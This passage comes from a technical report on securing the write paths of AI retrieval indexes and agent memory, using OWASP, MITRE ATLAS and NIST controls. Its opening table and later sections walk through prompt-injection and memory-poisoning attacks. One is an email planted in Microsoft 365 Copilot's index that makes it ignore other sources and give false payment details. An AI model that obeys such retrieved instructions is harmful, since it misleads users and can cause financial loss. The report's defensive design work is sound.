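| 7 | Emailed the text to an employee | T0093 | None |
| 8 | Hid the malicious part from the recipient | T0068 | Guardrails; AI Red Team (M0035) |
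| 9 | Gained a lasting entry in the index | T0070 | Guardrails; AI Red Team |
| 10 | Made the text look like an extract from a real document | T0071 | Guardrails |
| 11 | Had the instructions take effect when a search retrieved the email | T0051.001 | AI Telemetry Logging; Input and Output Validation (M0033); AI Red Team |
| 12 | Made Copilot rely on that email and ignore other results | T0053 | Guardrails; Guidelines (M0021); Model Alignment (M0022); AI Telemetry Logging; agent and tool permissions (M0026–M0028); human approval (M0029); limits on tools when untrusted data is present (M0030); Segmentation (M0032); Input and Output Validation; AI Red Team |
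| 13 | Made the answer cite the email as its source | T0067.000 | None |
| 14 | Could have caused a payment to the wrong account | T0048.000 | None |

The parent technique for step 11, Prompt Injection (T0051), also has links to production access control, guardrails, guidelines and model alignment.

The write happened between steps 7 and 9, when the email arrived and the system indexed it. Step 7 has no mitigation. The two mitigations at step 9 can filter the entry later or reveal the weakness in a test, but neither governs whether a stranger's email may enter the index. User training would also have done little to prevent the write, since the employee didn't need to open anything.

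Step 12 has the most mitigations, but several of them don't suit this attack. Human approval wouldn't help much, because the user wanted Copilot to search and would have approved it. Narrower permissions might not help either, since the search used an email that the user was allowed to read. Guardrails and validation are more promising because they could detect the instruction to ignore other sources.

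Even if a filter had removed every instruction, the false bank details would have remained. The researchers had written the text to match the likely question, so it could still have ranked highly in a search. A groundedness check, which compares an answer with trusted source material, would accept an answer containing those details if the check treated the whole index as trusted. To catch the error, it would need a separate supplier record that incoming email can't change.

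A write rule could have kept outside email in its own collection, recorded the sender in a database field, and barred Copilot from using that collection as the only source for payment details. Employees could still have searched their mail. The example security copilot needs the same arrangement for tickets that begin as emails. It can search them for context, but they stay separate from the runbooks (C) and can't by themselves justify closing an alert.

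MITRE classifies the case as an exercise, and the financial loss in the last step is hypothetical. Microsoft said at the time that it was investigating and improving its protections, so the case doesn't show whether the same email would work on Copilot today.

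## Setting write controls from NIST publications

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue has general controls on access, change and integrity that a company can apply to retrieval stores, while MITRE ATLAS offers mostly filters and test exercises for them. NIST wrote its controls for all kinds of information systems, so a team has to decide whether a control covers a vector index or an agent's memory, and then set the values the control leaves open. NIST is preparing control overlays that adapt the catalogue to AI, but its project page listed no public drafts of them in early December 2026.

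### Which documents contain controls

NIST's other AI security documents mostly describe attacks or desired outcomes. They can help a team justify a write control, but an engineer can't configure a database from them.

| Document | What it provides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 E2025, adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Names for attacks, with known mitigations | Final (2025) |
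| AI 600-1, Generative AI Profile | Suggested actions for managing risks | Final (2024) |
| IR 8596, Cyber AI Profile | Security outcomes, with notes on AI | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments |
| SP 800-53 | Security and privacy controls | Final; release 5.2.0 |
| IR 8605 series, control overlays | SP 800-53 controls adapted to AI | Concept paper and one annotated outline |

According to NIST's overlay project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The project's name changed from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October. NIST didn't alter earlier documents, so a search needs to include both the old and new names. "SI" is also the prefix of SP 800-53's System and Information Integrity controls, such as SI-7, which are unrelated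 to the new term.

### The attack taxonomy and the Generative AI Profile

AI 100-2 covers poisoning a RAG system's knowledge base under indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker controls content the system reads without having to type a prompt. The mitigations include training models to give retrieved text less authority than a user's instructions, filtering third-party data, and dividing work between models with different permissions. NIST warns that none of them gives full protection.

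Most of these measures take effect when a model reads the text, but dividing the work between models could also support a write rule. In the example security copilot, one model could read tickets without permission to save memories, and a second model that never sees the tickets could decide what to save. The second model would still depend on the first one's summary, which could repeat an attacker's claim.

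AI 600-1 lists suggested actions, including one to verify the provenance of training and test data and that RAG data is "grounded". "Grounded" usually describes an answer that its sources support, so it's unclear what it means for the sources themselves. As a write control, this action scores one on the concreteness test because it names the store. Another action is to reassess a model's risks after adding RAG. A team would do this when it adds the feature, but the copilot's reference index (A) changes with every sync.

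### Stored data in the Cyber AI Profile

The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to AI. It adds notes to each outcome under three headings. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" resisting attackers who use AI.

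The copilot belongs under both the Secure and Defend columns, and their advice can differ. For authentication (PR.AA-03), the Secure column has only "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", while the Defend column recommends giving each AI agent its own identity and treating it with the same precautions as a privileged user. A team would miss this recommendation if it read only the Secure column because that looks like the obvious one for protecting a store.

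The table scores the outcomes that come closest to write access and integrity. As before, only contributions to write control or integrity count.

| Outcome and advice, shortened | Store | Writer | Operation | Mechanism | Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-01: give AI systems unique, traceable identities | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| PR.AA-05: give agents only the permissions their role needs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
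| ID.AM-07: maintain provenance of AI datasets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ID.RA-07: keep changes to settings and training data under version control | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| PR.DS-01: protect data at rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PR.DS-10: protect data in use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PR.DS-11: keep tested backups of models, training data and settings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The outcome PR.DS-10 deals most directly with retrieval. Megas and colleagues compare a service that queries a database with SQL to one that searches by meaning. With the second, they write, "it is more challenging to control what data is shared". The concern is leakage, as in most of OWASP's 2025 vector entry, so the outcome scores zero here even though the example describes a retrieval store.

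The notes on stored data focus on training. They list "integrity poisoning" as a concern specific to AI, explain that models won't train well on tampered data, and conclude that the usual remedies apply, such as encryption and backups. Neither would stop an employee from adding a false page to the wiki. Backups would help with recovery, but the advice on what to back up covers models, clean training datasets and configuration files. A team following it literally could restore the copilot's model and settings but have no clean copy of its index.

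The provenance advice is similar. ID.AM-07 includes the useful warning that modified data "could indicate data poisoning has occurred". It also recommends recording "in-memory" data transformations, but this refers to a computer's working memory during training, so the recommendation doesn't apply to agent memory.

The advice on identity is easier to apply. Under PR.AA-01 and PR.AA-05, the copilot and the ingestion service would have separate accounts, each with only the permissions it needs, and the company would review those permissions periodically. Logs could then show which of the two wrote an entry. However, the Defend column for logging (PR.PS-04) lists only request data, response data and whether responses matched policy. Like OWASP's 2025 logging advice, it omits inserts, updates and deletions.

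Low scores are partly due to the format, since the Cybersecurity Framework describes outcomes and leaves the method to each organisation. Each outcome has references to SP 800-53 controls, which give more specific advice. For PR.DS-10, these include AC-3, SI-7 and SI-10.

The next draft may not be more specific. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, reports more than 1,400 comments and proposes two changes. One is to drop the priority numbers, from 1 to 3, that the current draft gives each outcome. That draft gives access permissions (PR.AA-05) top priority under Secure, so dropping the numbers would remove one reason for a team to start there. But NIST is probably right that one ranking can't suit every sector.

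The other change is to replace "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which readers found ambiguous, with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." NIST argues that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. That's true, but write access to a retrieval store does need AI-specific thought, because a copilot may act on a stranger's ticket that an ordinary program would only store as text.

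NIST also considered a definition to remind organisations to apply ordinary safeguards to "AI components, their integrations, and their output and action channels". This would have been better for retrieval stores, because a security team can easily overlook a vector index when listing what its existing controls cover. Some commenters wanted minimum standards for things like provenance checkpoints and agent privilege policies. These could specify where in the ingestion process a company must check a document's source. Neither of NIST's preferred changes includes minimum standards, although a second session, in May, covered AI agents.

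NIST planned to release the next draft in 2026. In mid-November, NIST's page for the project, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

### How six SP 800-53 controls reach a store

An SP 800-53 control is a short requirement with a longer discussion. Many controls have enhancements, which are optional additions numbered in brackets, such as SI-7(1). The table covers the six controls most relevant to writing data and protecting its integrity.

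| Control | Requirement in brief | Does it cover a vector index? | Does it cover a saved memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce approved permissions for information and system resources | Yes | Yes |
| AC-6, least privilege | Give users, and processes acting for them, only the access their tasks need | Yes | Yes |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Define, approve and enforce limits on who can change the system | Its settings, yes; its entries, only by interpretation | Same |
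| SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | Detect unauthorised changes to the items the organisation lists | If the organisation lists it | If the organisation lists it |
| SI-10, information input validation | Check that the inputs the organisation lists are valid | If ingestion is on the list | By interpretation, since the input comes from a model |
| SR-4, provenance | Record and maintain the provenance of listed systems, components and associated data | Supplied document packs, yes; single entries, by interpretation | By interpretation |

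AC-3 and AC-6 need the least interpretation because an index entry is clearly information and an ingestion service is a process. Neither control determines who should have access. AC-3 requires the system to enforce whatever permissions the company has approved, even if they let every analyst edit the runbooks (C). AC-6 gives a reviewer grounds to object to those permissions, since most analysts only need to read the runbooks.

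Least privilege (AC-6) is harder to apply to the copilot's memory (B) because the copilot needs some write access to save its conclusions. A company can narrow that access by letting the copilot add entries but not change or delete existing ones, or by limiting its writes to an untrusted area. But the company can't use AC-6 to separate true conclusions from false ones.

CM-5 applies to changes to the system, which clearly include replacing the embedding model or adding a knowledge source. It is therefore a good fit for the configuration write path, which OWASP's ASI06 guidelines barely cover. Adding a document looks more like everyday data entry, but it makes sense to treat additions to the runbooks as system changes. A new procedure can change what the copilot recommends as much as new software could, and there are few enough changes for a person to approve each one. Requiring the same approval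 for every synced ticket would stop the reference index from working.

SI-10 traditionally concerns the form of an input, such as its length, its character set or whether a number falls within range. NIST's discussion also covers screening inputs before they reach an interpreter, so that content isn't interpreted as commands. A language model can similarly process text in a retrieved document as instructions, so the control's purpose applies well here. However, the usual tests are poorly suited to this problem because a malicious instruction can be a valid English sentence.

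SR-4 belongs to the catalogue's supply chain family and suits the copilot's threat feed and any document pack the company buys. Under a broader reading, which a company can adopt in its own policy, SR-4 would also require each saved conclusion to record the ticket it came from.

SP 800-53B, a companion document, sets control baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The moderate baseline includes AC-3, AC-6, CM-5, SI-7 and SI-10, but not SR-4. A company that has implemented the moderate baseline may therefore have no provenance control.

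A company may also have the right controls in the wrong places. It could run SI-7 checks on the operating system files of every server and truthfully report that it has implemented SI-7, while nothing checks the vector index. The NIST presentation *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) proposes a gap analysis for this reason, noting that organisations don't apply every control to every component. An auditor should therefore ask whether the company has implemented SI-7 and request a list of the items it covers.

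### Filling in SI-7 for a vector index

SI-7 has two blanks, one for the software, firmware and information to check and one for the action to take after detecting an unauthorised change. The enhancement SI-7(1), integrity checks, lets an organisation choose whether to run checks at startup, after particular events, at a set frequency, or in some combination of these. The values below are one possible set for the copilot's reference index (A).

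| Blank | Value |
|---|---|
| Objects checked | Every entry's identifier, version, text, vector, source and time of writing; the list of current entries; the settings that name the sources and the embedding model |
| Frequency | Each entry when the copilot retrieves it; the whole index every 24 hours, at startup and after any restore or migration |
| Response | Withhold the altered entry, use a verified copy if there is one, alert the security engineer on duty, and keep the altered version as evidence |

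To make the check possible, the ingestion service calculates a hash for each entry *i* when it writes the entry:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(identifier, version, text, vector, source, time)

The service then adds the identifier, version and hash to a manifest, which lists every entry that should currently be in the index. It signs the manifest and stores it outside the vector database. The signing key also has to be inaccessible to the database's administrators.

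All the fields go into one hash because separate hashes would let someone pair an intact text with another entry's intact vector. The service should also calculate each vector itself and reject ready-made ones, since a hash can't show that a vector matches its text.

Some databases normalise or compress vectors when they store them, so the bytes they return differ from those the service sent, and every entry would fail the check. The service can avoid this by reading each entry back straight after writing it and hashing what the database returns. Before hashing, it should confirm that the returned vector is close to the one it sent.

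The manifest allows the check to catch more than edits:

| Change made directly in the database | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a text, vector or source | The hash doesn't match |
| Someone inserts an entry | The entry isn't in the manifest |
| Someone deletes an entry | The manifest lists an entry that the index lacks |
| Someone puts back an old version of an entry | The version and hash differ from the current ones |

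Checking entries at retrieval stops an altered one before the model reads it, but only the full comparison can detect a deletion, because a search never returns a deleted entry. If that comparison runs every 24 hours, someone could delete the entry that records a host as compromised, and the copilot might go without it for up to a day, or 12 hours on average if the timing is random. The runbooks are important, and there are few enough of them that an hourly comparison would take little compute.

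The scan should leave out fields that change in normal use, such as a count of how often the copilot has retrieved an entry, and the internal search index, which the database may rebuild at any time. An attacker who tampered with that index could hide entries without changing them. A team can partly detect this by running a few fixed questions every day and confirming that the expected entries come back.

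If the copilot discarded every entry that failed the hash check, an attacker with database access could remove a correct entry from its answers by changing one character of it. The response to a failed check described above therefore uses a verified copy where one exists. If none exists, the copilot should tell the analyst that it has withheld a source, so the analyst can look for it elsewhere.

Fully automatic repair can also destroy evidence. SI-7(5) covers automated responses, and a company could use it to restore the signed version immediately. If the repair overwrites the altered entry, investigators lose the best evidence of what information the attacker wanted the copilot to use.

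An assessor can test all this on a copy of the index by using a database administrator's account to make each of the four changes in the table and confirming that the check reports each one. The assessor would then run an ordinary sync, which should produce no alerts. If it does, staff will soon start ignoring alerts.

As published, SI-7 scores two on the concreteness test, one point for specifying an operation (unauthorised change) and one for a mechanism (integrity verification tools). With the blanks filled in, it scores five. It gains the point for specifying a writer because only entries that the ingestion service has signed count as authorised.

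### When a poisoned entry arrives by an approved route

After an attacker adds the false comment to the build-server ticket, the ingestion service hashes the chunk containing it at the next sync, adds the hash to the manifest and signs the manifest. Every later check passes because the entry has not changed since the service wrote it.

SI-7 can even protect the false entry. If an engineer notices the comment and deletes the entry directly from the database, the next scan will find an entry missing and raise an alert, and an automatic repair would restore the attacker's text. Corrections therefore have to take the approved route too. The engineer should either remove the comment from the ticket or block that ticket in the ingestion service, then let the service issue a new manifest.

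SI-7 has the same limit in the copilot's memory, where the memory service would sign a false conclusion like any other. Most of the other controls also let the ticket entry through. The ingestion service has permission to write, which satisfies AC-3, and it needs that permission, which satisfies AC-6. The comment would pass an ordinary SI-10 check because it's valid text of normal length.

A stricter SI-10 check might look for commands. In the annotated outline of its first overlay, NIST (2026) suggests that systems parse incoming data for system-level commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". The comparison is limited for a system that reads ordinary language, because a program can use SQL's grammar to separate commands from data, but English has no such boundary between a request and a description of one. The build-server comment also contains no command for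 such a check to find.

SI-10(5) is more promising because it restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. It also has a blank where the organisation must list those sources, which OWASP's 2025 advice on trusted sources lacks.

The value in that blank determines whether the control works. Entering "the ticketing system" would let the attacker's comment in, while "ticket text written by staff accounts" would keep it out, assuming the attacker doesn't control a staff account. The narrower value would also exclude useful reports from outsiders. A compromise is to put outsiders' text in a separate collection, the same remedy as for the Microsoft 365 Copilot attack.

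This compromise depends on knowing who wrote each part of a ticket, and SR-4 helps with that. A provenance record that gives only "ticketing system" as the source would be accurate but useless here. The ingestion service would need to record each comment's author and keep comments by different authors in separate chunks, because a chunk that mixes staff and outside text has no single trust level.

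### What the control overlays contain so far

NIST's announcement *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance. An overlay can also fill in the blanks that a control leaves to each organization. Pillitteri and Vassilev acknowledge that AI security guidelines "are often very high-level" and list a need for guidelines that assessors can apply consistently. An overlay for AI assistants could meet that need by naming the retrieval index in SI-7, so that each company wouldn't have to think of it itself.

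NIST has proposed five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents and AI developers. The January 2026 outline groups them into four overlays:

| Planned publication | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
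| IR 8605D | Using agents, single and multiple |

The copilot needs 8605B for its search and 8605D for its memory, and NIST planned to release these third and last. The agency first aimed to publish a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the outline, it moved the target for 8605 and 8605A to the third fiscal quarter, ending in June 2026, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. By early December 2026, the project page listed neither draft, so the first overlay was at least five months late.

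#### Retrieval in the assistant overlay

Retrieval is in scope for the assistant overlay. In September 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev described the use case as internal staff using a language model to summarise and analyse information. The model may be run by the company itself or hosted by a supplier. For each arrangement, NIST plans to consider RAG over the company's own data, over a mix of local and web sources, and over web sources alone.

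This division could be misleading for write access because it's based on where data is stored. The copilot's tickets are local, proprietary data, but some begin as emails from strangers. A team that applies lighter controls to "local" sources might therefore trust tickets an attacker can write to. It would be safer to classify sources by who can write to them.

The presentation lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks for this use case, but it gives sample controls only for model poisoning and labels them notional. These controls include AC-6, SI-7, SI-7(1), SI-10, SC-28 (protecting stored information) and SC-32 (partitioning a system). Most of them would suit a poisoned index equally well, but the presentation has no tailored text for any of them.

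#### Memory in the agent overlay

NIST gives less guidance on agent memory. *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page on the project's site, describes agents as systems that understand context, plan, adapt and execute tasks with limited human supervision, and adds coordination for multiple agents. These short descriptions don't mention memory, although an agent that adapts from one session to the next has to store something. The project page lists training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as examples of components to protect.

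The sample AC-6 entry in NIST's predictive AI outline applies least privilege to "non-human identities", including services and AI agents. It suggests that organisations consider giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents their own unshared identities, and it limits service accounts to specific datasets, model artefacts and computing resources. For the copilot, a team would also give the ingestion service and the memory service their own identities.

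This entry scores two on the concreteness test, for the writer and the mechanism. It doesn't mention writing, and "datasets" only loosely covers an index. It also gets no point for the check because of the word "consider". A company could consider separate identities, decide against them and still have followed the advice.

#### How much detail to expect

The outline has 11 sample controls. NIST adds discussion to all of them but doesn't change their wording, and it fills in a blank in only one, the frequency of vulnerability scans in RA-5. NIST calls for scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The first two are helpful, but the third still leaves organizations to choose the interval.

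If NIST treats SI-7 the same way, companies will still have to set their own scanning interval for a vector index. That may be reasonable, since a small runbook collection and an index with millions of tickets need different intervals. NIST would help more by listing what the check must cover, because leaving out vectors or deletions would be a mistake in either case.

NIST proposes SI-7 as an additional control for the predictive AI overlay, along with AC-3, CM-5, SI-10, SI-10(5) and SR-4. The outline only names them. Together with AC-6, they cover all six controls in the earlier table, so a company that starts with those six now is unlikely to find later that it chose the wrong ones.

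One of the outline's two scenarios is a predictive system that screens applicants' résumés and learns from later interviews and hires. Like the assistant in OWASP's résumé example, it is meant to accept documents from strangers, so this scenario will show how NIST handles untrusted writers. If NIST keeps SI-10(5) in this overlay, it will have to explain what a "trusted source" means when almost none of the writers are known. That explanation should also help with tickets from outside the company.

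The overlays will also assume that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, and may include an enhancement without its base control. A reader who treats an overlay as a complete list could therefore miss ordinary access enforcement. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and on whether the overlays need new controls that are not in SP 800-53. Controls on what an agent may save from its own output would be a good candidate, since none of the six controls addresses that directly.

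#### Agent security at CAISI

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also works on agent security. According to Pillitteri and Vassilev, its mandate includes developing best practices for AI security with other parts of NIST. Much of the work they list is testing, such as ten national security tests of models before release. In January 2026, CAISI published a request for information from companies and researchers on securing AI agents. The request contains no requirements, so a company can't adopt it as a control.

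#### Using the outline before the drafts appear

The overlays will be optional, and a company can write its own entries without waiting for them. The format NIST proposes has fields for the control, the baseline, the stage of the AI life cycle, any assumptions and the tailoring. The SI-7 values above would fit into the tailoring field. "Continuous" is the best fit for the life cycle stage, because the copilot's stores change every day even when nobody touches the model. The outline's other stages are model training, deployment and maintenance.

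SP 800-53A can help with testing because it contains assessment procedures for the controls in SP 800-53, and NIST intends the overlays to work with those procedures. NIST has also drafted a revision of IR 8011, which gives a method for identifying which SP 800-53 controls an organisation can test as part of continuous monitoring. The company would still have to add its own test cases for an index, such as changing a vector without changing its text. AISVS is a better source of requirements that already mention embeddings and memory.

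## Writing one set of write controls from all three bodies

OWASP, MITRE and NIST together give usable advice on most of the jobs involved in protecting a store, but none of them covers every job. In the table, "specified" means that at least one recommendation for the job scores four or five on the concreteness test. "Mentioned" means that the guidance refers to the job but scores lower or has no score. The number in brackets is the best score.

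| Job | OWASP LLM Top 10 | OWASP agentic guidance | AISVS | ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide who may write | Mentioned (3) | Mentioned (2) | Mentioned, ch. 5 | Specified (5) | Mentioned (3) |
| Check content before writing | Mentioned (3) | Specified (4) | Mentioned, ch. 2 | Mentioned (3) | Mentioned |
| Record provenance | Absent | Specified (4) | Unclear, ch. 8 | Specified (4) | Mentioned (1) |
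| Separate stores | Mentioned (2) | Mentioned (2) | Unclear, ch. 8 | Specified (5) | Mentioned |
| Limit the agent's own writes | Specified (4) | Specified (4) | Mentioned, ch. 9 and 10 | Mentioned (3) | Mentioned (2) |
| Log writes | Absent (0) | Mentioned (3) | Mentioned, ch. 12 | Specified (4) | Mentioned |
| Detect alteration | Mentioned (3) | Mentioned (3) | Unclear, ch. 8 | Mentioned (3) | Mentioned (2) |
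| Remove bad entries | Absent | Specified (4) | Unclear, ch. 8 | Specified (4) | Mentioned (2) |

The LLM Top 10 column uses the 2025 vector entry, except for the limit on an agent's writes, which comes from Excessive Agency in the 2026 edition. The AISVS ratings are based on what its chapters cover. "Unclear" means that chapter 8 covers the store but its subject isn't enough to tell whether it covers the job, so a team should check the individual requirements before treating the cell as a gap.

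Some ratings are arguable. ATLAS limits an agent's writes by confining the agent to its own scope, but it is rated only "mentioned" because the agent can still save any conclusion within that scope. NIST's rating for logging is based on AU-2, an SP 800-53 control that lets each organisation choose which events to log.

The scores behind the table also show what kind of detail is missing:

| Source | Recommendations scored | Median score | Name a writer | Include a check |
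|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10, 2025 vector entry | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OWASP threat guide, Playbook 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| ASI06 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| AISVS, C9.4.3 only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ATLAS Memory Hardening, revised | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile, draft | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| NIST SI-7, as published | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | – | 4 | 15 |

Fifteen of the 35 recommendations include something a tester could check, but only four name a writer. These totals are more informative than the medians, which are a poor guide to which document is best because the documents have different purposes and ASI06 loses points for a useful rule about reading.

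### Where the documents agree and differ

OWASP's agentic guidance and ATLAS both call for recording the source of every memory update, for provenance, and keeping earlier versions that a team can restore, for removal. A company that does neither would struggle to justify that choice using any of these documents.

OWASP's ASI06 and MITRE ATLAS differ on whether an agent can write its own conclusions to memory. ASI06 advises against letting an agent's output enter trusted memory automatically, while ATLAS allows an authenticated agent to write within its scope. The ATLAS rule is probably enough for an assistant that remembers a user's preferred language. The example security copilot needs the ASI06 rule because it can save a conclusion that silences alerts.

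None of the documents fully specifies how to detect alteration. SI-7 comes closest, but only once an organisation has filled in its blanks.

### Reading versus writing

For retrieval stores, the guidance specifies read controls more fully than write controls. OWASP's 2025 vector entry recommends partitions and logs mainly to address leaks. ATLAS links permission controls to extracting data from a RAG database, but it links only filters and test exercises to poisoning one. The trade press has a similar emphasis. TechTarget's *CISO's guide to vector database security* advises protecting incoming data, the store that holds it, and any program or account that can search it. That advice omits the programs and accounts that write to the store.

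Agent memory is an exception to the pattern. Playbook 2, most of ASI06 and Memory Hardening deal mainly with what gets saved and who saves it. Even OWASP's older LLM verification standard, in *V4. Model Memory and Storage*, covers both reads from and writes to long-term storage, although a separate requirement on knowledge bases is about detecting leaks.

### Memory versus retrieval indexes

Nine of the ten "specified" ratings come from rules written for agent memory. The tenth, from Excessive Agency, is about an account's permissions rather than a particular store.

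This imbalance partly reflects how the field classifies risks. Sotiropoulos places RAG poisoning among the risks of generative AI and memory poisoning among the new risks of agentic AI. This division doesn't suit the copilot, because a false ticket comment can move from the reference index (A) into agent memory (B) during a single investigation.

SP 800-53 is an exception because AC-3 and AC-6 apply to both retrieval stores and agent memory. ASI06 also covers RAG entries, so a team can apply its memory rules to a retrieval index without going beyond its scope. ATLAS has a clearer gap, although MITRE lists vector databases among the systems attackers may move to once inside a network.

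The rule about an agent's own output also applies to an index. If the copilot drafts the closing notes on tickets, the ingestion service will add those notes to the reference index, where the copilot can later retrieve its own guess and treat it as company history.

### Which writers deserve trust

The four recommendations that name a writer concern AI agents, AI systems or anyone outside an entry's scope. None helps a company decide whether to trust a particular employee, supplier or customer.

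At most, the documents derive one party's rights from another's. MITRE recommends that an agent acting for a user never have permissions the user lacks, and that a tool shared by several agents take on the permissions of whichever agent calls it. Under the first rule, if analysts can't edit the runbooks (C), a copilot acting for them can't either, but someone still has to decide what the analysts can do.

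SP 800-53 also has controls for screening staff (PS-3) and assessing suppliers (SR-6). These can help a company decide whether to hire a person or buy a feed, but they don't establish whether a comment from that person should influence a verdict on an alert.

It's reasonable for public guidance to leave the names to each company, but it could offer criteria. For the copilot, four questions seem useful:

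- Can the system reliably identify the writer?
- Would the writer gain from a false entry?
- Can someone check the entry against evidence the writer doesn't control?
- How much harm could the entry do before someone removes it?

A stranger who comments on a ticket does badly on the first two criteria. A senior analyst does well on both, but still shouldn't publish a runbook alone, because a false one could do a lot of harm. These criteria and the numbers in the control set below are this report's choices, and none of the documents requires them.

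### Controls for the reference index (A)

In the support column, "judgement only" marks a line that none of the documents supports directly.

| Line | Setting | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The ingestion service keeps staff text, low-trust text and the threat feed in separate collections | SR-4 for recording origin; OWASP's vector entry for partitions |
| Who may write | One unshared ingestion account; analysts and the copilot can only read | AC-6; PR.AA-01 |
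| Enforcement point | Database permissions, plus validation before embedding | AC-3; SI-10; OWASP's vector entry |
| Log record | Time, account, operation, collection, source document, passage author, validation result, and hashes before and after | AU-2; Memory Hardening, applied to an index |
| Copilot-drafted text | Goes into the low-trust collection | ASI06 |
| Additions to the threat feed | Go live after a 15-minute automated check | Judgement only |
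| Removals from the threat feed | Take effect after 24 hours, or sooner if an analyst approves | Judgement only |
| Pass-or-fail check | Attempt an insert, an update and a deletion from an analyst's account, the copilot's account and the ingestion account. Sync a ticket with one staff comment and one outside comment | AC-3; test cases are judgement only |

The check fails if the analyst's or the copilot's account can change anything, if the ingestion account can't, or if both comments end up in the same collection.

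The low-trust collection holds text from outsiders, text with no identifiable author, and anything the copilot wrote. The copilot can search it for context but can't close an alert on that evidence alone. The ticketing system has to label AI drafts when it creates them, because once an analyst accepts a drafted closing note with one click, the note appears under the analyst's name and the ingestion service can't detect that the copilot wrote it.

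Additions and removals have different delays because a false addition wastes time by making a harmless address look malicious, while a false removal can hide an address that an attacker is using. The 24-hour delay gives the supplier or an analyst time to notice a mistake, but it doesn't verify anything.

Unusually large updates need their own rule. The ingestion service could alert an engineer when an update is three times the normal size and hold the entries above that level for an hour. ATLAS suggests limiting how often memory is updated, and applying that idea to a feed is a judgement call. A real outbreak also causes a sudden rise in reports, so a longer hold would keep information from the copilot when analysts most need it.

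### Controls for agent memory (B)

| Line | Setting | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Each conclusion starts as unverified and stays within its own investigation until someone approves it | ASI06 |
| Who may write | The memory service saves unverified entries; an analyst from outside the investigation can approve them | ASI06 for the separation; the choice of analyst is judgement only |
| Enforcement point | The memory service, which runs outside the model; the copilot's own account can't write to the database | ATLAS on external validation (M0033); AC-3 |
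| Log record | Investigation, user, tickets and entries read beforehand, proposed text, reviewer, decision and expiry date | Playbook 2; Memory Hardening; AU-2 |
| Trust level | The lowest level among the material the copilot read | Judgement only |
| Expiry | 30 days if unverified, 90 days if approved | ASI06 for unverified entries; both numbers are judgement only |
| Review queue | At most 40 entries, with at most three from any one outside ticket | Judgement only |
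| Pass-or-fail check | Have the copilot save a distinctive false statement, then search for it from another investigation and again on day 31 | ASI06; test case is judgement only |

The check fails if the second investigation retrieves the statement before approval, if an analyst working on the original investigation can approve it, or if the copilot can still retrieve it on day 31. The tester should also approve a true statement and confirm that other investigations can use it, because otherwise a memory service that never shares anything would pass.

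To control an agent's writes, MITRE also suggests considering user confirmation once untrusted data has entered the model's context. The copilot would then ask for confirmation in nearly every investigation, because analysts routinely ask it to read tickets. They would soon approve the requests without checking them. A separate reviewer who sees the original evidence is more likely to catch a false claim.

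The limit of three entries per ticket prevents an attacker from using one ticket to fill the queue with dozens of proposals, which would stop analysts from approving anything else. An attacker with many email addresses could still open many tickets, so the queue should also alert someone when it is nearly full.

### Controls for the runbooks (C)

| Line | Setting | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Two senior analysts other than the author approve every addition, edit or deletion | CM-5; ATLAS on human approval (M0029) |
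| Who may write | One publishing account; five named senior analysts can approve | AC-3 and AC-6; the choice of five is judgement only |
| Enforcement point | A version-control system blocks unapproved changes, and database permissions block every other account | CM-5; Playbook 3, if runbooks count as "memory definitions" |
| Log record | Author, approvers, reason, old and new versions, hashes and time of publication | AU-2; Memory Hardening, applied to an index |
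| Integrity comparison | Every hour, against a signed list stored outside the database | SI-7; the interval is judgement only |
| Emergency change | One approver; the copilot labels the procedure provisional, and it lapses after 24 hours without a second approval | Judgement only |
| Pass-or-fail check | Submit a change with one approval through the normal route; edit a test runbook directly as a database administrator | SI-7 and CM-5; test cases are judgement only |

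The check fails if the change with one approval goes live or if the hourly comparison misses the direct edit. A change with two approvals should go through.

Under the emergency rule, a correct procedure could revert to the old version after 24 hours while responders are still using it to deal with an intrusion. The publishing service should therefore warn the incident lead several hours beforehand.

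The process used for the runbooks should also apply to the settings that determine which sources the copilot reads, which embedding model it uses and which entries need approval, because those settings are a write path too.

### Costs and other settings

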